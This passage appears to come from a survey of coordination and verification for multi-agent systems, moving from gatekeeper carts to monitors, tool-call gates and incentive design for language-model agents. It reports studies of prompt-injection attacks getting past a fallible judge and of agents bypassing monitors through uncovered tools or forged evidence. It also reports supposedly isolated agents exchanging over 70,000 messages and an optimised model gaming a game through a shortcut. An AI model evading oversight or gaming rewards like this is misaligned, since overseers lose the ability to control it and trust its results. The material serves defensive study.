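These theorems show that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every formula in a class, but a particular team may still have a guarantee. For example, two carts with separate sensors have an information fork, but they can still follow the eight-step timetable, which needs matching clocks and reliable wheels but no sensors.

Checking a proposed solution is also much easier than finding one. Given a finite-state model and a finite-memory controller for each agent, a model checker can decide whether every run satisfies an LTL formula. This works even if the architecture has a fork, because the model checker doesn't have to search for strategies. The controllers can come from contracts, a hand-written protocol, bounded synthesis or a guess.

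In particular cases, we can also prove that no joint strategy exists, as with the left turn across traffic. The undecidability results mean only that every method fails on some formulas, either by running forever or by stopping without an answer. Some questions about equilibria are also undecidable when agents pursue their own goals.

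## Monitoring and blocking actions that may be hidden

Separate filters keep the carts safe only if each cart obeys its own filter. A designer who cannot rely on that can use a *coordinator*, a program or authority that sets rules and permissions for the agents without carrying out their actions. For the carts, this could be a gatekeeper who opens and shuts gates at the ends of the passage. The gatekeeper's guarantees depend on which actions the gates can block and which the gatekeeper can detect.

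### Blocking events and detecting them

Supervisory control theory deals with this kind of problem. A *supervisor* runs alongside a system and enforces a requirement by disabling some of the system's events. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) credits the theory to Ramadge and Wonham.

Suppose the only gate is at cart B's end. The events are "A enters", "A leaves", "B enters" and "B leaves". They happen one at a time, and the theory records their order but not their timing. The carts must never be in the passage together.

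First, the requirement must be *controllable*, meaning that no event outside the supervisor's control can turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. Cart A has no gate, so if it may enter at any moment, it can do so while cart B is inside, and the gatekeeper can prevent this only by never letting cart B in. If cart A always checks the passage and stays out while cart B is inside, the requirement is controllable.

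The requirement must also be *observable*, because a supervisor that cannot tell two histories apart has to respond to both in the same way. Let P(s) be what the supervisor detects of a history s. The requirement is observable if, for any two permitted histories s and s′ with P(s) = P(s′), no event that could follow both is permitted after s but forbidden after s′.

Now let cart A check the passage as before, but give the gatekeeper no sensor for cart A:

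| What has happened | What the gatekeeper has detected | May cart B enter? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | yes |
| cart A has entered | nothing | no |

The gatekeeper has to treat both cases alike, so it must keep the gate shut. It can't tell the cases apart later either, because cart B is still waiting and cart A is still invisible. The carts never crash, and cart A can cross any number of times, but cart B never crosses. The belief support always contains both "empty" and "cart A inside".

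A sensor that detects cart A leaving would not be enough, because cart A may come round its loop and enter again, undetected, before cart B moves. A second gate, at cart A's end, would make that sensor useful. The gatekeeper shuts this gate as soon as cart A leaves, and then knows that the passage is empty and will stay empty. Cart B can cross next, followed by cart A. Blocking cart A's next entry removes the need to detect it, as long as the gatekeeper reacts before the next event.

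### Several gatekeepers

A large site may need several supervisors, each with its own sensors and gates. Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for local supervisors to keep a system's behaviour within a given range. The condition on what the supervisors detect is called *co-observability*. In the usual arrangement, an event can happen only if no supervisor disables it. Co-observability then requires that, for every forbidden event, at least one supervisor can disable it and knows from its own readings that it is forbidden. *Decentralized Supervisory Control with Communicating Supervisors Based on Top-Down Coordination Control* (2014) describes this as disabling the event "unambiguously".

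For example, suppose a wider passage can hold two carts but not three. Carts A and C come and go, and two gatekeepers can each lock cart B's gate. Gatekeeper 1 detects only cart A, and gatekeeper 2 only cart C.

| In the passage | May cart B enter? | Gatekeeper 1 detects | Gatekeeper 2 detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | yes | nothing | nothing |
| A | yes | A | nothing |
| C | yes | nothing | C |
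| A and C | no | A | C |

In the last row, one of the gatekeepers must lock the gate. But gatekeeper 1 has the same reading as in the second row, gatekeeper 2 has the same reading as in the third, and cart B may enter in both of those rows. So neither can tell from its own reading that the gate must be locked, although a single gatekeeper with both sensors could. They can still prevent an overload if gatekeeper 1 locks the gate whenever cart A is inside, but this also keeps cart B out when there is room. A message from one gatekeeper to the other solves the problem. Some decentralised control problems have no solution without such communication.

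Checking for co-observability is feasible with few supervisors. Lecture notes by Schmidt give a test for two supervisors that takes time proportional to |Y|³|X|, where |Y| and |X| are the numbers of states in the requirement's automaton and in the system's. With 25 states in each, that is about 390,000 steps. If the test fails, the designer can look for supervisors that permit less, but the notes cite a 2004 proof by Tripakis that this search is undecidable in general. Agents with separate sensors face the same kind of barrier in distributed synthesis.

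### What a monitor can enforce

Even with perfect sensors, a gatekeeper could not enforce every requirement, because shutting a gate never makes a cart move. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program and terminating it before it breaks one.

Such a monitor observes only the current run, so it cannot enforce a policy that compares possible runs. A ban on leaking secrets is one such policy, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different. The monitor also cannot observe future steps, so it must stop a run as soon as the steps so far violate the policy, since the run might end before later steps correct the violation. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that a monitor with these limits can enforce only safety properties.

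There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. It can enforce "nobody waits for more than 100 program steps" by stopping the program, but it cannot enforce "nobody waits for more than 100 seconds", because the clock keeps running after the program stops. Similarly, the gatekeeper cannot enforce the safety property "cart A completes a crossing at least once every 20 steps". If cart A stays at its end, the steps still pass, and no gate can prevent the violation.

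Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can edit the run by suppressing the program's actions or inserting others. They require a monitor to be *sound*, so that every run it outputs satisfies the policy, and *transparent*, so that a run that already satisfies the policy keeps its meaning.

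Editing monitors can enforce any reasonable *infinite renewal property*. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. For example, "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is an infinite renewal property but not a safety property. The monitor holds each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both. If the confirmation never comes, the payment never goes out, so the visible run still satisfies the policy.

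### Certificates for agents that use tools

Many agents built on language models act through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a program that sends an email, moves money or edits a file. These actions are often irreversible, and the agent often needs the result of one call before it can make the next, so a monitor may be unable to hold calls back and release them later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a theory of monitors that must decide immediately.

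The model is a *gate* that receives each proposed call and the history of calls already carried out. It can allow the call, block it or substitute another. Ray's running example is an assistant with three rules:

1. Never email personal information to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
3. Send nothing after the user revokes access.

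A program can check the second and third rules exactly. The first needs a *judge*, usually another language model, to decide whether a text contains personal information, and the judge can be wrong.

When all the checks are exact, a gate can enforce a policy without interfering with compliant runs if and only if the policy is a safety property, some run satisfies it, and the gate has enough memory to recognise whether a history is still acceptable. The gate does this by blocking every call that would make the history unacceptable. It cannot enforce the rule about payments and confirmations, even if it can substitute calls. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have followed.

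Ray also asks whether a program can check whether a set of rules ever blocks anything. This is undecidable if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, because such rules can simulate the counter machines described earlier. It is decidable if counters only go up, each rule compares a counter only with a fixed limit, and the rules do not combine different counts. The daily cap and the revocation rule both meet these conditions.

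With a fallible judge, the guarantee becomes a probability. Let β be the judge's miss rate, q the share of proposed calls that break a rule, and H the number of calls. If the calls are independent, the probability that at least one violation gets through is

1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

If one call in twenty is a violation and the judge misses one violation in ten, the chance of missing at least one violation over 100 calls is 39 per cent. To keep the risk for a whole run of H calls below δ, the designer can set the judge's threshold on known violations so that it misses at most δ/H of them. For a risk of 5 per cent over 20 calls, this means missing at most one violation in 400. The allowed miss rate shrinks towards zero as H grows, so the certificate cannot cover an endless run. Ray has a version that calibrates on whole runs and avoids dividing by H, but those runs also have a fixed length.

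The certificate assumes that violations during deployment resemble those used for calibration. An attacker can break this assumption by altering the text the judge reads. If this raises the miss rate by up to η, the bound on the risk rises to δ + Hη. In the example, an increase of one percentage point in the miss rate would raise the bound from 5 to 25 per cent.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges, but after a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Records of runs without a gate therefore cannot show how well a gate will work.

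In Ray's experiments, 23 judges scored 132 instructions, of which 35 were attackers' goals. With a target miss rate of 5 per cent, the calibrated threshold made every judge block everything. At 10 per cent, one of the better judges missed only 1 per cent of the violations but wrongly blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions. Ray then ran an agent through 949 episodes with each of two gates and with none:

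| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| model with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| model with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller model's gate prevented most attacks by blocking most calls, while the larger model's gate made no statistically significant difference. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller model's gate, and five succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as evidence that a gate can lead an agent into an attack, though chance differences between runs could explain some of them.

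### Proving a protocol for language-model agents

Most of the shields described so far require a model of what can happen next. Nobody has a reliable one for a language model, whose next action may be almost any text. A designer can still write down the protocol the agents are supposed to follow and prove properties of it.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, automate this for teams of agents that exchange messages and share resources. Their method works as follows:

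1. A language model reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the shared resources, and the channels on which each agent may send messages. A *lock* on a resource lets only one agent use it at a time.
2. The model writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation for concurrent algorithms, which a program translates into the specification language TLA+.
3. A model checker called TLC explores every order in which the agents could act and every choice they could make, within limits such as three waiting messages per channel.
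4. If TLC finds a violation, it outputs the sequence of steps that led there. The language model uses this counterexample to repair the protocol, and TLC checks it again.

In one recurring kind of error, an agent that collects work from the others stops after the expected number of messages. If another agent's tool has failed and that agent sends its work again, no agent is left to receive it. Such a protocol can succeed in every trial run and still deadlock the first time a tool fails at the wrong moment.

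Xia and colleagues tested the method on 48 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the protocols. Thirty passed on the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 passed after one to four repairs, and 20 of the 29 repair attempts dealt with deadlocks. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and every check took less than a minute.

Within the chosen limits, TLC proves that the protocol cannot deadlock, that no two agents can hold the same lock at once, and that no agent finishes with a lock still held or a message unread. Xia and colleagues do not check liveness, because some tasks legitimately let a reviewer reject a draft any number of times.

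The proof doesn't cover the agents themselves. Each agent receives its verified steps as part of its instructions, and a monitor rejects any message or lock request outside the declared list. The monitor does not check the order of the steps, so an agent can still take two locks in the wrong order and cause a deadlock that following the protocol would have prevented. The following percentages come from 432 simulated runs of each arrangement, with GPT-5 mini as the agents. "Livelock" means that agents keep acting without making progress.

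| Arrangement | Objectives met, on average | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the instructions, with the monitor | 89.4 | 81.5 | 8.8 |
| Protocol in the instructions, without the monitor's checks | 86.2 | 69.7 | 21.1 |
| A mediator performs all messages and locking | 78.4 | 44.7 | 4.5 |
| Group chat only | 75.0 | 29.3 | 32.6 |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so more than half its runs left something unfinished.

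With a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two arrangements. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol for the difference. However, the agents without the monitor's checks also had the protocol in their instructions, so the comparison is better evidence that enforcing the protocol helps than that verifying it does.

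A second experiment isolates the effect of verification. On 15 tasks, agents under the same monitor used either a protocol that had passed TLC or one that had not. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1 per cent of runs with the unverified protocols and 14.1 per cent with the verified ones. The verified protocols helped most when the experimenters made tools fail.

Repairs can also limit what the proof covers. When TLC ran out of time on a hard task, some repairs simplified the protocol's retries and branches. The proof then holds only for the simpler protocol, which may leave out coordination that the original task needed.

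### Checking tool calls against a manual

A single agent may also have to follow a written procedure, such as a company's rules for booking travel. Blocking calls that break the procedure may not be enough to get the work done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a study in which a guard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the review gives most of the field's main claims its lowest certainty rating.

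Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, therefore built a shield that also tells the agent what to do next. In their example, an agent must check the distance before it books a trip, may not book a flight of under 500 km, and may book business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seat left. The first rule becomes

¬*book* W *check*.

W is a weaker form of "until" that also holds if the check never happens, as long as no booking happens either. An agent could satisfy this formula by doing nothing, so the specification adds F *booked*, which over a finite run means that a booking must succeed before the agent finishes.

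A program turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. In every position, it marks the calls that would make a violation unavoidable and the calls that bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. A solver checks details such as the ticket class. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the shield blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is unfinished, up to a preset number of calls. A second version of the shield acts while the language model is writing a call. It prevents the model from writing forbidden tool names and makes useful ones more likely.

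The tests used four sets of 43 to 57 tasks each. The figures are the percentages of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five runs. This is a demanding measure, since an agent that succeeds in 83 per cent of runs on every task would score only about 40 per cent.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With the shield | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
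| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so some of these gains could individually be due to chance, but all eight are in the same direction. On the retail tasks, the open model Gemma 4 scored 16 alone, 19 to 21 with three other guards, and 40 with this shield. Anand and colleagues found that agents under the other guards often kept repeating a blocked call because nothing directed them to a permitted one.

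The game establishes which calls are compatible with the formulas, but nobody has proved that the formulas match the manual. Claude Opus 5 translated the manuals, and other language-model agents tested the translation on sample runs and sent disagreements back for revision. Anand and colleagues say that agreement on these samples is only some evidence that the translation is correct. Such errors are common. On one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. At run time, another language model, which can also make mistakes, turns the task description and some tool results into the facts that the formulas refer to.

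### Actions that bypass the monitor

A monitor must also connect separate calls. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent requests protective medical markings for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo list and then sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable by itself, but a marked medical aircraft may not carry ammunition. In simulation, a planner that ignored the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the paper's shield and in none with it. After the shield refused a call, about four in five episodes still reached an acceptable outcome.

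Kekatos and colleagues also report that the protection fails if the agent has tools that the monitor does not cover, or if someone can forge the evidence it relies on. Schneider made the general point in 2000. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the designer has found every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. An assumption that agents cannot communicate needs checking too. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI-testing organisation METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

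If agents make an exchange outside the monitor's channels, the proof no longer describes the real system, as happened when the carts' model omitted brake failure. Adding the exchange to the model may leave the agents few permitted actions. If a coordinator can neither detect nor block an action, the remaining option is to make it unattractive, for instance through payments and penalties.

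## Agents that follow their own incentives

Filters, contracts and verified protocols provide guarantees only if the agents follow them. A cart owned by another company may have its own goal, and will then obey a rule only if doing so serves that goal. The designer therefore has to predict which strategies such agents will choose and check whether the requirement holds under those strategies.

### Equilibria for temporal goals

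Game theory's usual prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, describe how this works when each agent i has a temporal-logic formula γᵢ as its goal. The agent's payoff is 1 if the trace satisfies γᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. Strategies σ₁, …, σₙ form an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every other strategy σᵢ′ it could use,

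payᵢ(σ₁, …, σᵢ, …, σₙ) ≥ payᵢ(σ₁, …, σᵢ′, …, σₙ).

An agent that already achieves its goal has nothing to gain, so we only need to check the agents that fail.

*Rational verification* checks whether a requirement φ holds in equilibrium. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib et al., 2020) describes two versions of this check. If φ holds in *some* equilibrium, the designer can recommend strategies that satisfy φ and that no agent gains by abandoning alone. If φ holds in *every* equilibrium, the designer doesn't need the agents to accept a recommendation. The second condition is trivially true if the game has no equilibrium, which can happen when strategies may not be random, so the designer should also check that an equilibrium exists.

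### Three equilibria for two carts

Let cart A's goal be GF *doneA* and cart B's be GF *doneB*. Both carts can see the whole passage. They brake automatically just before a crash, but they can't reverse inside the passage. At least three outcomes are equilibria:

- **Taking turns.** Each cart waits for the other to finish before it enters. Both cross infinitely often, so neither can gain.
- **Blocking.** Each cart enters as soon as it can and keeps driving until something stops it. They enter together and come to rest face to face in cells 2 and 3.
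- **Starvation.** Cart B enters as soon as it can, every time, while cart A stays at its end forever.

Neither cart can end the blocking by changing its strategy alone. Cart B's strategy keeps it outside the passage for only one step in every five, and cart A needs four steps to get through. If cart A enters just as cart B leaves, cart B comes in from the other end one step later and they meet. If cart A waits, it does not cross. No strategy achieves cart A's goal, so it gains nothing by changing, and the same is true of cart B. Cart A cannot escape starvation for the same reason.

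The requirement that both carts cross infinitely often therefore holds in some equilibrium but not in every one. A stricter concept, *strong Nash equilibrium*, also requires that no group of agents can change strategies together in a way that benefits every member. This excludes blocking, because both carts would gain by agreeing to take turns, but it still allows starvation, because cart B already meets its objective and would gain nothing from an agreement.

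Equilibria can also depend on threats. For goals in the restricted form GR(1), Gutierrez and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists exactly when there is a trace that eventually repeats the same cycle forever, and on which the other agents can prevent any agent that fails its goal from achieving it by leaving the trace. In this equilibrium, each agent follows the trace and punishes any agent that leaves it. For example, if cart A wanted to cross as often as possible, cart B could deter it from jumping the queue by threatening to drive in and block the passage. Cart B would lose its own crossings if it carried out the threat. Nash equilibrium doesn't require that cart B be willing to do so, but a refinement called *subgame-perfect equilibrium* does.

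### Rules that work in every equilibrium

A designer who controls part of the system can try to remove the bad equilibria. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions of this problem, which is called *rational synthesis*. In the cooperative version, the designer may also tell the other agents what to do, as long as the advice forms an equilibrium. In the non-cooperative version, the designer's part must work whichever equilibrium the others play.

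Two ways of running the gates at the ends of the passage show the difference. Here the carts' wheels always grip, and a cart that has entered can't stop until it is out. One gatekeeper opens the gates strictly in turn, waiting for each cart to cross before opening the other's gate. Taking turns is an equilibrium, so this gatekeeper solves the cooperative problem. But both carts waiting forever is also an equilibrium, because if only cart A stopped waiting, it would cross once and the gatekeeper would then wait forever for cart B.

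Another gatekeeper lets a turn lapse if the cart doesn't use it within one step. Each cart can then cross infinitely often whatever the other does. A cart that failed to do so could switch to a strategy that succeeds, so both carts succeed in every equilibrium. Checking which goals an agent can secure alone is therefore a useful test of a set of rules, because those goals hold in every equilibrium.

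### How hard it is to check

Gutierrez and colleagues show that, for agents that see the whole state, the difficulty of finding an equilibrium that satisfies a requirement depends on the form of the formulas. An agent with a *mean-payoff* goal tries to maximise the long-run average of a number attached to each state.

| Agents' goals | Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete: doubly exponential time in the worst case |
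| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete: a polynomial amount of memory is enough |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

The carts belong in the third row because "infinitely often" goals already have the GR(1) form. For LTL goals in general, the program EVE can check whether an equilibrium exists, check whether a formula holds in some or every equilibrium, and construct the strategies. EVE assumes that every agent sees everything.

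When agents observe different things, the existence of an equilibrium is still decidable for two players but undecidable for three or more. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017) proves undecidability for three players, even if everyone can see the payoffs. *Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Games with Partial Observation* (2014) proves the same for LTL goals in networks of identical players. Both results build on distributed synthesis, which is undecidable when the architecture has an information fork. Two of the players stand for the agents with separate information, and the third plays the environment.

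As in distributed synthesis, the problem is easier when the players' information is ordered. Berthon and colleagues prove that the existence of an equilibrium is decidable for any number of players if their observations can be ranked from coarsest to finest and their strategies are deterministic. With k different levels of observation, the algorithm takes (k + 1)-fold exponential time.

To test for an equilibrium, the algorithm must consider every agent's alternative strategies, each of which may use only what that agent can see. This restriction would break the ordering that makes the search possible. But when the other agents' strategies are fixed and nothing is random, each alternative strategy leads to a single run. The agent could choose its actions for that run in advance and carry them out without observing anything, so seeing more would not help it. The algorithm can therefore let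 the deviating agent see everything, which restores the ordering.

Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues study agents that try to maximise the probability of achieving their LTL goals in a system with random transitions, such as those caused by slipping wheels. In this setting, it is undecidable in general whether some equilibrium satisfies a given formula with probability one.

### Paying an agent to satisfy a formula

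A coordinator can pay agents to change their incentives instead of hoping they reach a good equilibrium. *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* (Savas, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) calculates the cheapest payments that lead one agent to satisfy a formula with the highest possible probability. The formula must be *co-safe*, meaning that a finite beginning of the trace is enough to satisfy it, as with "eventually visit region A".

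The agent plans N steps ahead, carries out the whole plan, and then plans again. Let Vₙ(s) be the most it can expect to earn from state s over steps n to N of its plan, without payments, and let Qₙ(s, a) be the most it can expect if it takes action a first. The smallest payment that makes a its only best choice is

Vₙ(s) − Qₙ(s, a) + ε,

where ε is a tiny positive amount. Savas and colleagues call this the *cost of control*.

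This cost depends on where the agent is in its plan. Suppose cart A earns 10 for each crossing it completes, takes five steps to cross, and plans six steps at a time. A coordinator wants it to stay at its end for five steps while cart B crosses.

| Step of cart A's plan | Best earnings without payment | Best earnings if it waits now | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | ε |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 + ε |
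| 3 to 5 | 0 | 0 | ε each |

The coordinator pays almost nothing for the delay at step 1, because cart A can still finish a crossing within its plan. At step 2, the coordinator has to pay for the lost crossing. After that, cart A can no longer finish in time, and a head start on the next crossing has no value within its plan. The coordinator pays just over 10 in total.

To find the cheapest sequence of payments, the method adds the current step of the plan to each state. It then uses linear programming to find the behaviour with the lowest expected cost among those most likely to satisfy the formula. This takes polynomial time. However, a co-safe formula covers only one crossing by cart B. If cart A had to give way infinitely often, the coordinator would have to keep paying forever.

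Savas and colleagues assume that the coordinator knows the agent's rewards and how far ahead the agent plans, and that it pays only if the agent takes the specified action. They also show that if the system is deterministic, the coordinator need not reveal its objective. An agent that follows the payments could therefore serve a purpose it would have refused had it known.

### Paying for outcomes when actions are hidden

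The coordinator can pay for a specific action only if it can tell whether the agent took it. Economists call the situation where it can't tell the *hidden-action problem*. *Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) sets out the standard model. Each action has a known cost and leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. The *principal*, who hires the agent, sees only the outcome, so the contract assigns a payment to each outcome. The agent then picks the action that maximises its expected payment minus the action's cost.

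Consider an agent that should check the passage before each run. A check costs it 1 and lowers the risk of an accident from 0.05 to 0.01. The coordinator can't see the check, so it charges a penalty P for each accident. The agent prefers to check if

1 + 0.01P ≤ 0.05P, which means P ≥ 25.

Now let the law, or the agent's limited funds, cap penalties at 10 per event. A check then saves the agent only 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 in expected penalties, which is 0.6 less than it costs. The coordinator can close this gap with random audits, for instance of the agent's sensor logs. If an audit catches a skipped check with probability 0.06 and also leads to a penalty of 10, the expected costs of one run are:

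| | Agent checks | Agent skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | 1 | 0 |
| Expected accident penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected audit penalty | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The agent is indifferent when the detection probability is 0.06, and any higher probability makes checking strictly better. The audits must also be accurate. If they wrongly accuse the agent in 1 per cent of the runs where it did check, the detection probability has to rise to 0.07. The agent loses 1.1 per run even if it behaves well, so the coordinator may have to pay it at least that much to take the job.

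An agent that always checks still has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, of at least one accident over 100 independent runs. Without checks, the probability would be about 0.994. The incentives reduce the expected number of accidents from five to one, but they don't guarantee "never an accident", and over an endless run an accident is almost certain. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the agent is already doing the safest thing it can.

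Delayed penalties can also fail when an agent adds up only what it earns over the next N steps, as in the model of Savas and colleagues, because a penalty that arrives later doesn't affect its choice. The coordinator could then demand a deposit or audit the agent within its planning horizon.

In the standard model, linear programming finds the best contract in polynomial time. Finding it can be much harder if the agent may try several times and present only its best result. Ezra and colleagues give an efficient method for this case if the principal pays a fixed share of the reward and the attempts are independent. If the attempts are correlated, even finding a contract within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard.

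### Hidden effort in a team

With several agents, the outcome may not show whose effort was missing. Suppose two carts can each do a track check that takes effort worth 1 and saves the team 1.5 in damage, and they split the savings equally. Each check is worth doing for the team, but the cart that does it gets back only 0.75, so neither cart checks. A cart would need at least two thirds of the savings from its check to make the effort worthwhile. The carts can't both get two thirds, because their shares of the team's result must add up to one.

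*Moral hazard* is an incentive problem in which an action is burdensome to the agent and others can't observe it well. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in teams in 1982. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, summarises Holmström's central result that if effort is hidden and the team must divide exactly what it produces, generally no sharing rule leads every agent to make the efficient effort.

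One remedy is to stop requiring the carts' shares of a loss to add up to the total loss. An outside party could charge each cart the whole loss of 1.5 for any missed saving, instead of half, and both carts would then check. If a saving were missed anyway, the outside party would collect twice the loss. It would have to keep the surplus, because returning it to the carts would weaken their incentive to check. Monitoring, as with the audits, is another remedy.

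### Moral hazard among language-model agents

Malenfant turned this problem into a text game for language models. In the basic version, each of two agents has a list of options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, so each agent chooses between two jobs:

- **Local work.** The agent answers a question for a reward of 0.35.
- **A query.** The agent gives up that reward and pays 0.10 to learn the other agent's unsafe option. It can then post an anonymous warning.

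Finally, each agent picks an option from its own list. It earns 0.15 for the best safe option, plus 0.50 if both agents choose correctly. If agents pass on and use what they learn, and can't choose correctly without a warning, the payoffs are:

| | Other agent queries | Other agent works locally |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent works locally | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Like the carts, these agents have a good equilibrium and a bad one. An agent that switches alone would lose 0.05 if both were querying and 0.45 if both were working locally. An agent should therefore query only if it believes the other will query with probability above 0.90.

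Malenfant tested 14 open-weight models and four others. These are the results for five of them, which each played 45 games without special training. "Team success" means that both agents chose correctly.

| Model | Query rate (%) | Team success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 77.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1 | 22.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44.4 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26.7 | 0 |
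| Random valid actions | 55.8 | 11.7 |

Some failures had causes other than a choice to put local reward first. Muse Spark and Fable gave fewer than half their answers in a valid format. Some smaller models queried often but rarely passed on the results. Gemma-2-2B queried 77.8 per cent of the time, but useful information reached the other agent in only 9.2 per cent of cases.

Supervised training on example games raised SmolLM3-3B's team success from 0.9 to 64.7 per cent. The same training raised Qwen3-0.6B's query rate from 0.4 to 74.5 per cent, but its team success reached only 0.7 per cent because it seldom passed on a correct warning.

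A method called GEPA, in which a model reviews its own scores and rewrites its instructions, produced a more instructive failure. It raised Muse Spark's team success to 100 per cent while its query rate fell to 0.3 per cent. In the original game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Muse Spark had learned to skip that option and take the next best, so it no longer needed a warning. Malenfant then froze the instructions and changed where the unsafe option appeared:

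| Muse Spark 1.1, team success (%) | Highest value unsafe | No link to value | Lowest value unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 22.2 | 89.1 | 100 |
| After GEPA | 100 | 12.5 | 0 |
| After CREDIT | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, trains on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no shortcut works in all of them. It also replays each game without the query and credits the query only if it led to a better result than the best alternative. After this training, Muse Spark queried every time in all three versions of the game.

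The same weakness affects any contract that rewards outcomes. An agent that has found a pattern in past accidents may use it to avoid accidents while skipping its checks, and lose no reward until the pattern changes. Meanwhile, the coordinator's accident figures would look excellent. Only an audit of the checks, or a test under changed conditions, would reveal that the agent was skipping them.

### Whether equilibrium describes these agents

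In a second experiment, Malenfant tested whether models follow their private incentives. The other agent was now a script that always queried, and the model's share α of the team reward varied. A query raises the model's private payoff only if α is above 0.35 + k, where k is the cost of the query. For example, when k = 0.10 the threshold is 0.45, so an equal share of 0.5 is enough.

Across nine query costs, the share at which GPT-5.6 Sol began to query differed from this prediction by an average of 0.013, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never queried just below the predicted boundary and always queried just above it. An incentive scheme could rely on behaviour this predictable, at least in this game.

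Other results fit the theory less well. When querying went against their private interest, Fable still queried 97.9 per cent of the time and Opus 46.3 per cent, although both had identified the better payoff in every comprehension test. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. But Fable's behaviour towards a scripted partner didn't carry over to the original game, where it had a real partner and seldom queried.

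Sol also departed from equilibrium when both agents were free to choose. With a query cost above 0.15, an agent does better by working locally even if the other queries, so "both query" is no longer an equilibrium. The team still does better if both query than if both work locally, until the cost reaches 0.30. At 0.30, the team no longer gains, and an agent earns 0.15 less by querying than by working locally, even if the other queries. Sol still queried 70 per cent of the time at that cost and almost stopped at 0.40, so it behaved more like an agent choosing a plan for the pair than one responding to its own incentives.

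Results from negotiation tests are also mixed, though they cover only two small models. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no agent can gain by bidding anything other than its true value. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 winning bids, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. With both models, the bidder with the highest true value won every time.

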